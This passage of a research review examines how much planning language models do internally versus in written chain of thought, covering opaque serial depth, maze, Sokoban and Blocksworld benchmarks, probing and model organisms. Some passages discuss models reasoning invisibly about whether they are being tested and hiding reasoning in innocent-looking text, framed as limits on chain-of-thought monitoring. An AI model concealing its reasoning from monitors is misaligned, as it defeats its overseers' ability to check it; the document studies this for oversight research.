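These tests measure what models manage to do without writing. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) examines how much the models' architecture allows them to do without it. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computations, each depending on the one before, that a model can run without an intermediate step that a person can read, such as a written token.

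To measure a network's depth, the researchers break the network into simple operations that combine at most two numbers. Adding four numbers has a depth of two, because the network can add two pairs in parallel and then add the results. Adding *n* numbers has a depth of about log₂ *n*. Parallel operations don't add depth, so a wide network can do a lot of arithmetic and still have little depth. The researchers calculated upper limits on depth of 4,490 for Google's Gemma 3 1B and 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B. These limits count elementary operations, not reasoning steps.

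In an ordinary transformer, depth grows with the number of layers but only slowly with the length of the text, because the count restarts at each written token. If a network passed its activations back to its first layer instead of writing tokens, each step would add a forward pass of depth, so 1,000 steps would give it about 1,000 times the depth.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, made the measure easier to apply by fixing what counts as readable. Roughly, tokens count if the model first learned their meanings from human text, even if later training has made its reasoning hard to follow. In an online version of the work, Redwood Research gives an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

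layers × (4⌈log₂ *width*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *length*⌉ + 17)

Width is the number of values that represent each token, length is the number of tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. No open model that reasons in text exceeded 17,000, and depth had grown slowly over recent years.

In the star-graph experiments, Xu and colleagues' small transformer had eight layers and a width of 128, and the example with three branches takes 30 tokens to write. The formula therefore gives a depth of about 8 × (28 + 5 + 17) = 400. They also trained a 32-layer version, with a depth of about 1,600, which still failed at four steps.

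### Does the graph ceiling predict the broader results?

Xu and colleagues argue that scale alone does little to improve latent planning, since without examples GPT-5.4 got only one step further than GPT-4o. But with examples in the prompt, the limit rose from four steps for GPT-4o to seven for GPT-5.4. The versions they tested were 19 months apart, and at Ward and colleagues' doubling rate, the time horizon would have grown about threefold in that time. The two measures have no common unit, but the results with examples suggest that path-finding improved along with other abilities.

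The ceiling poorly predicted what later models could do. Xu and colleagues thought it was unlikely to disappear abruptly in the most capable models of the time. Their star-graph results stop at GPT-5.4, but the chain of lookups is a fairly similar task, and Astra followed all ten links without an error. The chain is easier in one respect, because the model doesn't have to choose between branches. It also measures only execution, so Astra could be as bad as GPT-4o at discovering a long strategy from final answers and still execute one it had learned another way.

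Astra's architecture may be part of the reason for its improvement. Press reports say Astra is a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers several times before producing each token. Repeating the whole stack *k* times multiplies the opaque serial depth by *k*. But *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who put the depth of Astra's computation graph "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not say how OpenAI measures this, or whether it covers one token or a whole reply. If the figure is comparable to opaque serial depth, a modest increase in the depth the architecture allows came with a very large improvement in the model's performance.

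For oversight, the execution limit matters more than the discovery limit once a model has been trained. Xu and colleagues see the depth ceiling as support for monitoring written reasoning, since a model that can't plan far internally has to plan in text. Ward and colleagues judged that GPT-5.5's three minutes might be enough to decide whether to comply with an instruction or whether it is being tested, but probably not to work out a long-term scheme. They call their figures a lower limit on hidden reasoning, because better prompts might reveal more and a model could learn to hide reasoning in innocent-looking text. Astra's results make the margin smaller, but the existing benchmarks are too easy to measure by how much.

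## How do frontier models plan when they can write out their reasoning?

A frontier model that cannot solve a puzzle in one forward pass may still solve it by writing out its reasoning. This chain of thought looks like the counterpart of the Sokoban network's thinking steps. In both cases, a network with fixed weights does more computation before it answers or moves, which usually improves the result.

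### More time to compute

Writing out reasoning helps language models much more than extra thinking steps help the Sokoban network, whose success rate on medium levels rose by about five points. In *From Pixels to BFS*, which reports tests from April 2026, GPT-5.5 solved 15 of 100 mazes when it had to answer immediately, 92 with a low reasoning budget and 96 with a medium one. Eight of those 15 mazes were nearly empty, with a straight path to the goal. The Sokoban network already has a plan of some kind when it starts its extra steps, whereas GPT-5.5 could solve few of these mazes without writing out its reasoning.

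Thinking steps and written reasoning also carry different information forward. The Sokoban network keeps its whole memory after each thinking step, so two rival routes can both stay active at different strengths. A transformer can use its activations from earlier tokens, but a result from one of its last layers can return to the first layer only as a written token. Because that token names one thing, the model normally has to write about one route and then the other to develop both at length.

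Each thinking step also repeats the same operation, whereas a chain of thought can switch between copying out a maze, counting squares and checking an earlier claim. This flexibility makes a chain of thought useful for almost any problem, but a model can also use the extra text badly. At medium effort, Claude Opus 4.7 used 22 per cent more tokens than at low effort but solved 29 mazes instead of 31.

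The Sokoban network's pacing is in one respect a closer parallel to written reasoning than the thinking steps that experimenters impose. The network learned to pace during training, much as reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to write at length before they answer. But unlike a language model, which reads what it has written, the network gets no new information from walking in a loop around the warehouse.

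In *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026) built small networks that fall somewhere between the two. For a Sudoku, the network keeps a list of the digits still possible in each cell. It runs its four layers 16 times, crosses out digits that now look impossible, and starts again from the shorter lists. If this doesn't finish the puzzle, it picks an unsolved cell, guesses a digit and continues. The network carries only the lists from one step to the next, and a person can read them.

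A version with 800,000 parameters solved 99.999 per cent of a large set of hard Sudokus, and one with 1.8 million solved 99.8 per cent of a set of 30-by-30 mazes. Running the layers once instead of 16 times cut accuracy on the Sudokus from 99.9 to 48 per cent, so small networks can also depend heavily on extra computation. The Sokoban network's modest gain probably reflects how much computation it already does before each move. But Davis and colleagues designed the crossing out and the guessing themselves and trained a separate network for each kind of puzzle, whereas a language model has to decide what to write down.

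### Mazes written out as text

The maze benchmark has 110 pictures, with grids from 5 by 5 to 20 by 20. A model must say whether a path to the treasure exists and, if so, give a shortest one move by move.

In their visible reasoning on these mazes, Claude models write the picture out row by row as a grid of walls and open cells, then try a path, back up when they hit a wall, and try another. The paper calls this breadth-first search in prose, though the traces it quotes look more like depth-first search with some guessing. OpenAI doesn't reveal GPT-5.5's full reasoning, so the evidence that GPT-5.5 works the same way is indirect. Its success depends on how much it can write, and it has trouble with long routes.

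The search itself seems to work well. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 31 mazes when given a picture and 90 when given the correct grid as text, because with the picture it had been searching competently through the wrong maze. Models did not switch to another method when a prompt forbade text grids and step-by-step search. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still mapped the rows, and GPT-5.4 solved 17 of 20 mazes with that prompt, compared with 19 with the usual one.

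GPT-5.5 solved only four of the ten 20-by-20 mazes outside the main set, and three of those four had no route to find. Only two of the six failures reached the 8,192-token limit on what the model could write, although the paper presents the result as a search running out of room. In three other failures, the model gave a path of the right length, but the scoring rejected it. Some of these paths may have been correct, because the answer key lists at most 50 shortest paths for each maze. The test is therefore weak evidence of a ceiling on written search, even for GPT-5.5.

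### Sokoban without the difficulty

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) tests frontier models on far simpler levels than the Sokoban network solves, so the comparison is less direct than it would be on the same levels. Each level is a corridor one square wide, with the player at one end, the target at the other and a single box between them. The player only has to keep walking in the same direction. The corridors are 5 to 100 squares long, and an answer counts only if it has exactly the right number of moves.

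They tested DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss-120B, all released in 2025. Accuracy fell steeply in corridors that needed more than about 25 moves. The team attributes this mainly to miscounting. If a model has a probability *p* of losing count at each square, it gets a corridor of *n* squares right with probability

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With an error rate of 2 per cent per square, the formula gives a 60 per cent chance of success for 25 squares but only 13 per cent for 100. It does not explain why GPT-5-mini did unusually well at around 50 squares, though the model may have memorised something similar.

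Another experiment supports the counting explanation. GPT-5-mini did only modestly better when it just had to describe the corridor in a formal planning language and a conventional planner found the moves. In most failures, the description was valid but did not match the actual corridor, so the planner solved the wrong problem. Like the Claude models with the mazes, GPT-5-mini had trouble getting the puzzle into text. The Sokoban network doesn't have this problem because its memory has one place for each square of the board.

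SokoBench provides little evidence about planning, because a corridor with one box leaves no choice of pushes. It also provides little evidence about the frontier models of late 2026. There seems to be no published re-run with a newer model, so it is unclear whether the 25-move limit still holds. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports a success rate of 34 per cent for a system of language-model agents on what appear to be the same corridors, against about 13 per cent for GPT-5-mini alone, but it does not test a newer model.

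Results on other planning problems suggest that it may not. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, 2025) tested models on new tasks modelled on those of the International Planning Competition, using software to check every plan. In an updated version of the paper, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 tasks, while the best conventional planner solved 234. GPT-3.5 had solved none. When meaningful names in the task descriptions were replaced with arbitrary ones, Gemini did worse but remained competitive.

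### Near-optimal plans for block towers

In Blocksworld, the planner rearranges towers of blocks on a table, moving one block at a time from the top of a tower. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* that this resembles the star graph, with the table as the source and each tower as a branch. The model receives a shuffled list of facts such as "b34 is on b3", so it has to work out which blocks are above the one it needs.

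In most of their problems, no tower contains more than one of the blocks needed for the goal. The shortest plan then has

2 · (total number of blocks covering the needed ones) + 2 · (number of needed blocks − 1)

actions. It takes two actions to move each covering block to the table and two to put each needed block in place. In one example, the goal is to put b3 on b16. Seven blocks cover b3 and three cover b16, so the shortest plan has 2 · 10 + 2 · 1 = 22 actions.

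Gemini 3 Pro found optimal plans for some problems with more than 100 needed blocks. It also did so when given the problems as abstract changes to a graph, with no mention of blocks or tables, although it then began failing on smaller problems. The conventional planner LAMA failed beyond about 25 needed blocks, but it had only 60 seconds per problem.

In the set that scaled up the number of needed blocks, about 58 per cent of Gemini's plans were valid, but only 21 per cent of problems got an optimal plan. The paper describes Gemini's plans as following the optimum with "near-perfect precision", which can be true only if most of the other valid plans were barely longer than necessary. When each tower contained two needed blocks, which makes the order of moves matter more, the success rate stayed the same, but only 10 per cent of problems got an optimal plan and valid plans were typically 25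 to 35 per cent too long.

These problems can also be solved with a simple procedure, which is to clear the blocks above each needed one, put them on the table, and then build the tower from the bottom. A model that knows this procedure can produce an optimal plan without comparing alternatives. Gemini's token use suggests that it did this. Whatever the size of the problem, successful attempts used about 47 thinking tokens per action in the shortest plan, or roughly 1,000 for the 22-action example. The number of tokens needed to search through alternatives would normally grow much faster than the length of the plan.

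Google's interface provides only summaries of Gemini's reasoning, but they are consistent with this. In the example, the summaries list the blocks above b3, then those above b16, then the moves. They don't show how Gemini finds the right fact in the shuffled list each time it looks up what is on top of a block. Bohnet and colleagues suggest that Gemini's activations may represent the towers as a kind of map, but they couldn't test this without access to the activations.

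### Does the written search decide the move?

A chain of thought can contain a search tree that has little to do with the answer. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, using four-in-a-row, a game on a board of four rows and nine columns in which players may fill any empty square. They ran 1,404 games between 27 models or settings and analysed the 14 whose complete reasoning they could read, which excluded GPT-5, Claude and Gemini.

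GPT-5 converted each reasoning trace into a tree of the moves considered in it, and these trees closely matched ones a person had drawn. The trees' average maximum depth ranged from one to about three and a half moves, counting both players' moves. Models that considered more first moves won more often. Looking further ahead made no measurable difference to how often they won once the number of first moves was taken into account.

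To find out how the trees related to the chosen moves, Chen and colleagues gave each position *s* a score *h*(*s*), based on patterns such as three pieces in a row. They then combined it with the scores of the positions *s*′ that the model had considered next:

*V*(*s*) = (1 − *γ*) · *h*(*s*) + *γ* · best *V*(*s*′)

"Best" means the highest value when the model is to move and the lowest when its opponent is. If *γ* is 1, the formula counts only the ends of the branches, and if *γ* is 0, it ignores everything after the first move. The *γ* that best predicted the models' moves was close to 0 for every model. When only one of these two extreme versions predicted the move correctly, it was the *γ* = 0 version 1,236 times and the *γ* = 1 version 512 times.

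This result depends partly on how the formula scores positions. With a more general set of patterns, *γ* was still 0 for 10 of 13 models or settings, but it was between 0.21 and 0.44 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and both settings of GPT-OSS-120B, so their deeper branches may have had some influence.

The team also edited the reasoning of three models and had each model choose its move again. The table gives the percentage of turns on which each model's move changed.

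| Text left out | Branch of the chosen move | Largest other branch |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision and the whole branch | 32.0, 38.8, 60.2 | 1.2, 0.0, 0.4 |
| The same, but with paragraphs about only the first move put back | 4.1, 2.5, 4.5 | 2.1, 0.0, 1.7 |
| The same, but with paragraphs about only the opponent's reply also put back | 3.7, 2.1, 2.4 | 1.7, 0.0, 1.7 |

The top row shows that the written reasoning affects which move the model chooses. Leaving out the discussion of the chosen move often led the model to another move, while leaving out the discussion of a rejected move hardly ever did. The next row shows that the model needed only the paragraphs about the first move to choose it again.

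The deeper lines may still have affected the model's reasoning when it wrote them. Suppose a model works through four moves and concludes that its first move is strong. That conclusion may mention only the first move, so it would be put back into the model's input with the shallow paragraphs, even though it reflects the deeper analysis. The experiment shows only that the model doesn't need to reread the deeper lines. To find out whether they shaped the conclusion, the team would have to change a deep line, for example by inserting a winning reply for the opponent, and let the model write the rest of its reasoning again.

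In the Sokoban network, editing a later part of the plan can change an early push, and in Leela, damaging information about the third move makes the right first move less likely. The trees these language models write out look more like textbook search than anything in either network, but there is less evidence that the deeper parts of those trees affect what the model chooses.

### How much is settled before the model writes it?

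If a model worked out its answer internally and then wrote an explanation, a probe should find the answer in its activations early on. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (ICML 2026) tested this on 12 tasks, using Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model trained for the study on those tasks with reinforcement learning.

On tasks that require a chain of exact steps, a probe could detect the answer only at the end. When the models had to say whether a digit occurred an even or odd number of times, the probe did no better than chance after they had counted the second-to-last digit. After the last one, it gave the right answer a probability of 0.97 for the specially trained model and 0.94 for Qwen3-32B. The whole string was in the prompt from the start, so a model that could count it internally could have found the answer earlier.

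Another task resembled the small planners' tasks. The prompt listed edges that formed either one large loop or two smaller ones, and the model had to decide whether a path connected two nodes. The answer became readable only after the model had written out a complete path or loop. Small transformers trained on connectivity can solve such problems in a single forward pass, so not all transformers face this obstacle.

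On questions about general knowledge, the probe often found a hint of the answer within the first few tokens. These hints were less accurate than the answers the model gave when it skipped reasoning, so they look more like early guesses than finished plans. They still helped to identify questions that didn't need reasoning. When the hints were used this way, Qwen3-32B skipped its reasoning on 16.2 per cent of questions in a common-sense test but on none of the digit-counting problems. Average accuracy across all the tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

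These results don't fully support the paper's description of models as "myopic". A model can select a method, such as counting the digits from left to right, long before it computes the answer, and a probe for the answer would not detect that. The experiments also used probes without interventions, and neither model was at the frontier in 2026.

Activations can also contain information that never reaches the text. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters on parts of planning problems. When the models judged whether a proposed answer was valid, they were right 50 per cent of the time on average, while a probe on their activations was right 66 per cent. The probe learned from the correct answers, so part of its advantage may come from its training rather than from knowledge the models failed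 to express.

In the same study, larger model size and written reasoning helped models check individual actions and their effects, but helped much less with questions about everything that could or could not eventually happen. For these questions, the models were better at using the results of a search than at carrying one out. On one such task, Qwen3.5-27B scored 56.9 per cent with written reasoning and 70 per cent when the researchers supplied a complete list of what was reachable. When the model had to write a program to produce the list, it scored only 35.4 per cent, mostly because it described the problem incorrectly or made mistakes in the enumeration.

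### A written sequence of latent steps

On these puzzles, frontier models seem to work through most of the long sequence in text and compute the individual steps in their activations. GPT-5.5 solved few mazes without writing, and Gemini's thinking grew in proportion to the length of its plans. But each written step depends on a forward pass that finds the right fact, detects a wall or picks a branch to explore. How much a model has to write depends on the task and the model. GPT-6 Astra can follow ten links in a chain of lookups without writing, so it may be able to skip steps that earlier models had to write out.

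This makes the Sokoban network's thinking steps a better match for what a language model does from one written token to the next than for a whole chain of thought. Research on the Sokoban network may suggest what to look for between tokens, such as two branches that suppress each other before the model writes about one of them. It can't explain why a model draws a grid or predict when it will go back and recount, because the Sokoban network makes no similar choices.

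Written reasoning also affects what researchers should edit. In the maze-solving transformers Stan and Terry, researchers changed a maze connection in the activations, and the route sometimes changed to match. With a language model, they could have it copy a maze from a picture into a text grid, then add a wall to the grid and let the model continue. If its route avoided the new wall, the written grid would be serving as its world model. If the route went through the wall, the model would be relying on the original picture or on something in its activations, and the text would be a poor guide to its plan.

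## When can a finding about a small planner be carried over to a frontier model?

A small network can resemble a language model at one level but not at another. For instance, the Sokoban network's thinking steps are more like what a language model does between two written tokens than like a whole chain of thought. So whether a finding carries over depends on what someone wants to conclude from it.

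### Four kinds of claim

The weakest claim is that it is possible for ordinary training to produce a network that plans, without anyone building planning into it. One well-tested example establishes this, but only for the kind of training it used. A network that learned to plan from rewards in a puzzle doesn't show that a network can learn to plan by predicting text.

A claim about mechanism is a claim that the large model uses the same algorithm as the small one. To support it, researchers have to intervene on the large model and show that its steps fail or change as they would if it used the small network's algorithm. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that words like "mechanism" and "circuit" refer to different things in different papers. Two teams can therefore report the same circuit after testing different things.

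Claims about quantity, such as how many steps ahead a frontier model plans, require either measuring that model or using a trend across models that has correctly predicted the result for a model it was not fitted to. On star graphs, a small transformer had a limit of three steps, and GPT-5.4's seven could not have been predicted from that limit.

Finally, someone might claim that a method for detecting plans in a small planner, such as a probe or patching technique, also works in a frontier model. To test this, researchers need large models in which they already know, by some other means, when there is a plan and when there isn't. They need the cases without a plan because a tool that always reported one would be right in all the others.

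A method for studying a small planner can work on a frontier model even if the two plan by different mechanisms, because a probe may decode the same kind of information from networks that compute it differently. The method can also fail when the mechanism is the same, if the frontier model stores the results in a form that the probe can't decode.

### The case for transfer

People who expect findings to transfer usually argue from similarities in training. Small planners and frontier models are both trained by repeatedly adjusting their weights to reduce an error or increase a reward. If preparing for later steps helps both kinds of model do their tasks, training should tend to produce it in both.

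*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) gives induction heads as an example of a component that appears wherever it is useful. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. This helps almost any model that predicts text, and researchers have found induction heads at similar relative depths in models of many sizes, where they develop similarly during training.

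The universality hypothesis generalises this idea. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the hypothesis that networks that learn related tasks converge on similar internal solutions, whatever their architecture or starting weights. Trott quotes a 2020 paper in which Olah and colleagues imagined that, if the hypothesis were true in its strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" that recur from model to model. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to study a few important models and hope that those stopped changing every year. Olah and colleagues also allowed for an intermediate case, in which some lessons transfer and others don't.

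A related idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis, is that models represent things more similarly as they grow and train on more data. This would support generalising from one frontier model to another, but it gives less support for generalising from small planners, which are neither large nor broadly trained.

The third argument is practical. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) treats model organisms as a way to validate hypotheses about what the parts of a network do. Taufeeque and colleagues could inspect all 96 channels of the Sokoban network by hand, but nobody could inspect a whole frontier model that way. Even if the network's algorithm turned out to be unique to Sokoban, it would still give researchers specific things to look for in other models.

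Arithmetic provides the best precedent. Researchers first worked out how one-layer transformers do modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock face. These networks place each number at an angle on a circle, and the proposed "Clock" algorithm adds the angles. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, then looked for the same method in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which have six to eight billion parameters.

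"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" found that the models it studied represent a number by its position on four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and along a line. To test whether GPT-J uses this representation, the paper gave it an addition problem with the wrong first number and patched in activations for the right one. Patching in a reconstruction built from only the circles and the line raised the correct answer's score about 86 per cent as much as patching in the real activation. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers together at the last token. Layers 14 to 18 then produce a representation of the sum, and later layers turn it into the answer.

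Knowing how a tiny network did arithmetic helped researchers find something similar in much larger models, and interventions confirmed that it affects those models' answers. The larger models were still far from the frontier, and a rival explanation is that language models do arithmetic using heuristics in particular neurons.

### The case against

The Sokoban network differs from a frontier model in nearly every respect that could affect planning, including its training objective, data and board-shaped memory. Its input also shows the goals, and it has only four moves to choose from. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens and may have to infer the goal.

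The choice of task is probably the most serious problem. Sokoban leaves a network with no easy alternative to planning. Failing to plan ahead seldom does as much harm in ordinary text, and the Qwen-3 models seem to have learned to plan only piecemeal. Small networks also take shortcuts when they can, as the transformers trained on random graphs did. The small planners therefore show what training produces when someone has removed the shortcuts, which nobody has done for pretraining data.

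A model trained from scratch on one task can learn a different method from a pretrained model, even when the task is as simple as addition. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found that pretrained models add using two kinds of periodic feature. Slowly varying features give the approximate size of the answer, while quickly varying ones give details such as whether it is even or odd. Models trained from scratch on addition used only the slowly varying features and were less accurate. Starting them with a pretrained model's token representations fixed this.

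A network trained on the same addition task would have been a poor guide to how language models add. Networks trained on modular addition were a better guide, even though that task is less similar, and nobody could have known this without looking inside the language models.

### The clock and the pizza

Evidence that two small networks can learn different algorithms for the same task would challenge universality more directly. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported such a case. They trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers modulo 59, where the answer starts again from 0 after 58. One version learned where to direct its attention, and the other had fixed, uniform attention. Both placed the numbers on circles but seemed to combine them differently.

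An ordinary clock face shows the difference. To add 3 hours to 10 o'clock, the Clock algorithm adds 90 degrees to 300 and gets 390, which is the same direction as 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock. The Pizza algorithm instead takes the point halfway between the two numbers. For all pairs with the same sum, these midpoints lie on one line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. The method fails when the numbers are opposite each other, because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums are different.

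If *a* and *b* are the numbers, *c* is a possible answer and *w* is the angle between successive numbers, the two algorithms give *c* these scores:

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor shrinks the differences between Pizza's scores for the possible answers as the numbers get further apart. When Zhong and colleagues isolated a single circle in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for 75 per cent. Gradual changes in attention strength or network width caused sharp switches between the two algorithms. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of Pizza in parallel, each with a different spacing.

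Two later papers dispute this finding, which seemed to count against carrying a mechanism over from a small network to a large one. McCracken and colleagues argue that both kinds of network follow the same abstract procedure. Each neuron responds to a group of answers that are close together on its circle, and the network finds the answer where many such groups overlap. They compare this to breadth-first search, which remains the same algorithm whether a programmer stores the waiting nodes in a queue or a linked list.

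Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined two networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. In the supposed Clock network, the inputs to a group of neurons formed the same flat disc as in the Pizza network, with two dimensions accounting for over 99 per cent of the variation. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice. Architecture still makes some difference, because another of their networks, which receives the two numbers side by side instead of added together, formed a doughnut shape that needs four dimensions.

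The two papers share their lead authors, so they are not independent confirmations. Still, the 2023 result is no longer a clear counterexample to universality. The dispute also affects the precedent from language models, because a Pizza network also represents the sum as an angle, though more weakly when the numbers are far apart. Finding a representation of the sum in GPT-J therefore supports the claim that it adds using circles, but doesn't by itself show that it adds angles as a Clock network would.

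Whether two networks use the same algorithm depends partly on how abstractly we describe it. A more abstract description covers more networks but predicts less about any one of them. For example, path-finding transformers all "use the graph to find a route", but we couldn't work out from that description which activations to edit.

### Five ways for mechanisms to match

Trott tries to make "the same mechanism" more precise by distinguishing five ways, or axes, in which parts of two models can correspond:

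- **Functional:** they do the same job.
- **Positional:** they are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
- **Developmental:** they appear at a similar point in training.
- **Relational:** they interact with other parts in the same way, as when one head always uses the output of another.
- **Configurational:** they occupy a similar region or form a similar shape in the space of weights or activations.

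Trott regards functional correspondence as the minimum. The other axes provide further evidence and help to specify what someone expects to carry over.

Trott tested the scheme on one of the simplest components of a transformer, attention heads that look mainly at the token just before the current one. The test covered Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine copies of each size trained from different random starting weights. Trott measured every copy at 16 points in training.

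Heads that attend to the previous token appeared at very similar times across models. Attention to that token rose sharply after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens, and the training step alone accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in how strongly a model's top head attended to it. The curves of two copies of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for models of different sizes. In larger models the rise began slightly earlier, was steeper and reached a higher peak.

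The location of the heads was much less predictable. In the 14-million-parameter model they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the copy, and their location showed little consistency across model sizes. A researcher who knew only which layer held such a head in one Pythia model could easily look in the wrong layer of another.

This is close to a best case for generalisation, as Trott acknowledges. The models had the same training data and closely related designs, and almost any language model needs to know the previous token. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the output, so even functional correspondence remains unproven here. Heads like these could carry out the first step in the path-finding transformers, which is to join the two ends of each connection. That step would be a better candidate for transfer than the algorithms that follow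 it, because those already differ among the small networks.

### How reliable are model organisms?

Calling a small planner a "model organism" suggests that it is more closely related to frontier models than it is. *On model organisms*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that findings in mice can apply to humans because the two species have a common ancestor and evolution shaped both towards the same objective. The post proposes using the term only for models that come out of a realistic commercial training process, which would include Google's Gemma but exclude the Sokoban network.

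In AI safety, the term more often means a language model that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave or to have some odd habit. They test whether interpretability tools can discover the trained behavior. Work from 2026 shows that the test results depend heavily on how they trained the model.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained two models, each with about a billion parameters, to have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Then they tried to detect the quirks with four tools, including activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

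Some versions were far easier to read than others, although they behaved alike. The ranking of the training methods often changed with the quirk, the tool or the underlying model. The quirk was usually among the hardest to detect when the team added it during the model's normal training instead of afterwards. Models that had learned a quirk only by imitating another model's outputs were also much harder to read than most. The oracles identified the quirk in these models 16.3 per cent of the time, compared with 41.1 per cent in models trained on it directly. Changing the order of the training data made little difference for the one quirk the team tested this on, so chance variation between training runs is unlikely to explain the gaps.

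In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) suggest that some of this variation comes from damage done in training. They recommend checking that a model organism shows the intended behaviour, keeps its general abilities, and produces natural-looking text and activations. Across 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, the logit lens tended to reveal more about the quirk in models that had kept more general knowledge (correlation 0.76).

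The relationship was less consistent in models that Wang and colleagues trained to be biased in medical reasoning. Among the racially biased models, another tool revealed more in those that had kept more medical knowledge. Among the gender-biased models, it revealed less in those that had kept more conversational ability. These are correlations, so damage to the models may not have caused the differences.

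None of this work concerns planning, and the largest of these models had eight billion parameters. But it is relevant to claims about methods, because a small planner is an extreme case of narrow training. In the Sokoban network, 59 of the 96 channels hold parts of a path, so a probe has little else to mistake for the plan. A probe could make that mistake more easily in a frontier model, whose activations also carry information about grammar, facts, tone and much else.

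Plans fill most of a small planner's network, so finding them there is weak evidence that a tool will work on a frontier model. Failure would be more informative, since a tool that can't find plans in a small planner is unlikely to find them where they make up a smaller share of the network. Some safety researchers build model organisms to be hard test cases. *Three types of model organism* describes "worst-case" ones, which are supposed to be at least as hard for a tool as any real case. A worst-case planner, trained to hide its plans among unrelated activations, would be a much harder test for planning probes than a Sokoban planner is.

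Differences in architecture may be a bigger obstacle than differences in size. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compared three types of circuit in six models and found that the design of the attention layers was a better predictor of a circuit's layout than the number of parameters. In models with grouped-query attention, where several heads share some of their computations, one or two heads performed most of a circuit's function, and removing them had a clear effect. In models with standard attention, the function was spread across more heads and was harder to disrupt. This suggests choosing intermediate test models by their architecture as well as their size.

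### The extrapolator's circle

Biologists and economists have long had to draw conclusions about one population from experiments on another. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls the central difficulty the extrapolator's circle in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*, which Trott reviews in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. Researchers need to know that a model organism resembles the target in the ways that matter before they can rely on it, but if they know that much about the target, they no longer need the model organism.

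The Sokoban network would be a good guide to a frontier model's planning if both built plans in the same way. But to know whether they do, we would have to find out how the frontier model builds its plans.

Steel answers that researchers can work out the process in the model organism, identify the stages where the target is likely to differ, and check only those stages in the target. He calls this comparative process tracing. His main example is aflatoxins, poisons that cause cancer in rats but not, as far as experiments showed, in mice. Researchers couldn't ethically give them to people to see which animal was the better guide.

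Researchers instead compared how mice, rats and humans process the poison. The first phase of metabolism was similar in all three. In the second phase, mice neutralised the poison very effectively, but rats and humans did not. Later stages, such as DNA damage, also looked similar in rat cells and in human cells grown in the laboratory. The rat was therefore a better guide to humans than the mouse, and researchers could establish this without running the whole experiment on people. Comparing a late stage can be especially informative if any important earlier difference would show up there.

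*Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* reaches a compatible conclusion from the history of statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. It compares four strategies for extrapolation and argues that a strategy is more reliable the more directly it establishes that the mechanisms are similar.

Planning might involve a series of stages: training rewards foresight, the network represents a later step, that representation changes an earlier step, and perhaps the network compares alternatives. Small planners and frontier models are most likely to differ in the first and last stages, because Sokoban heavily penalizes careless moves and makes alternative routes easy to represent. Patching a later word to see whether the words before it change tests a late stage of this process. If they change, the model must represent the later word somehow, whatever happened in training. But many algorithms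 could produce the same result, so it is better evidence that a model plans than of how it plans.

The circle is also less strict in AI than in medicine. The main obstacles to experimenting on a frontier model are cost and outsiders' lack of access to its weights, and neither prevents the company that built the model from running the experiments. Trott considers the objection that automated tools might eventually make it easy to examine every new model, removing the need to generalise, but replies that researchers would still need a theory of what makes models alike to interpret the results.

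### How much should a small planner change our minds?

Bayes' rule gives a way to measure the strength of this kind of evidence. Suppose someone thinks that there is a 50 per cent chance that frontier models plan internally. They then learn that researchers have found small planners. Suppose also that this discovery had a probability of 0.9 if frontier models plan and 0.7 if they don't. These numbers are made up, but the second should be fairly high, because a task like Sokoban pushes a network to plan whether or not predicting text does. The new probability is

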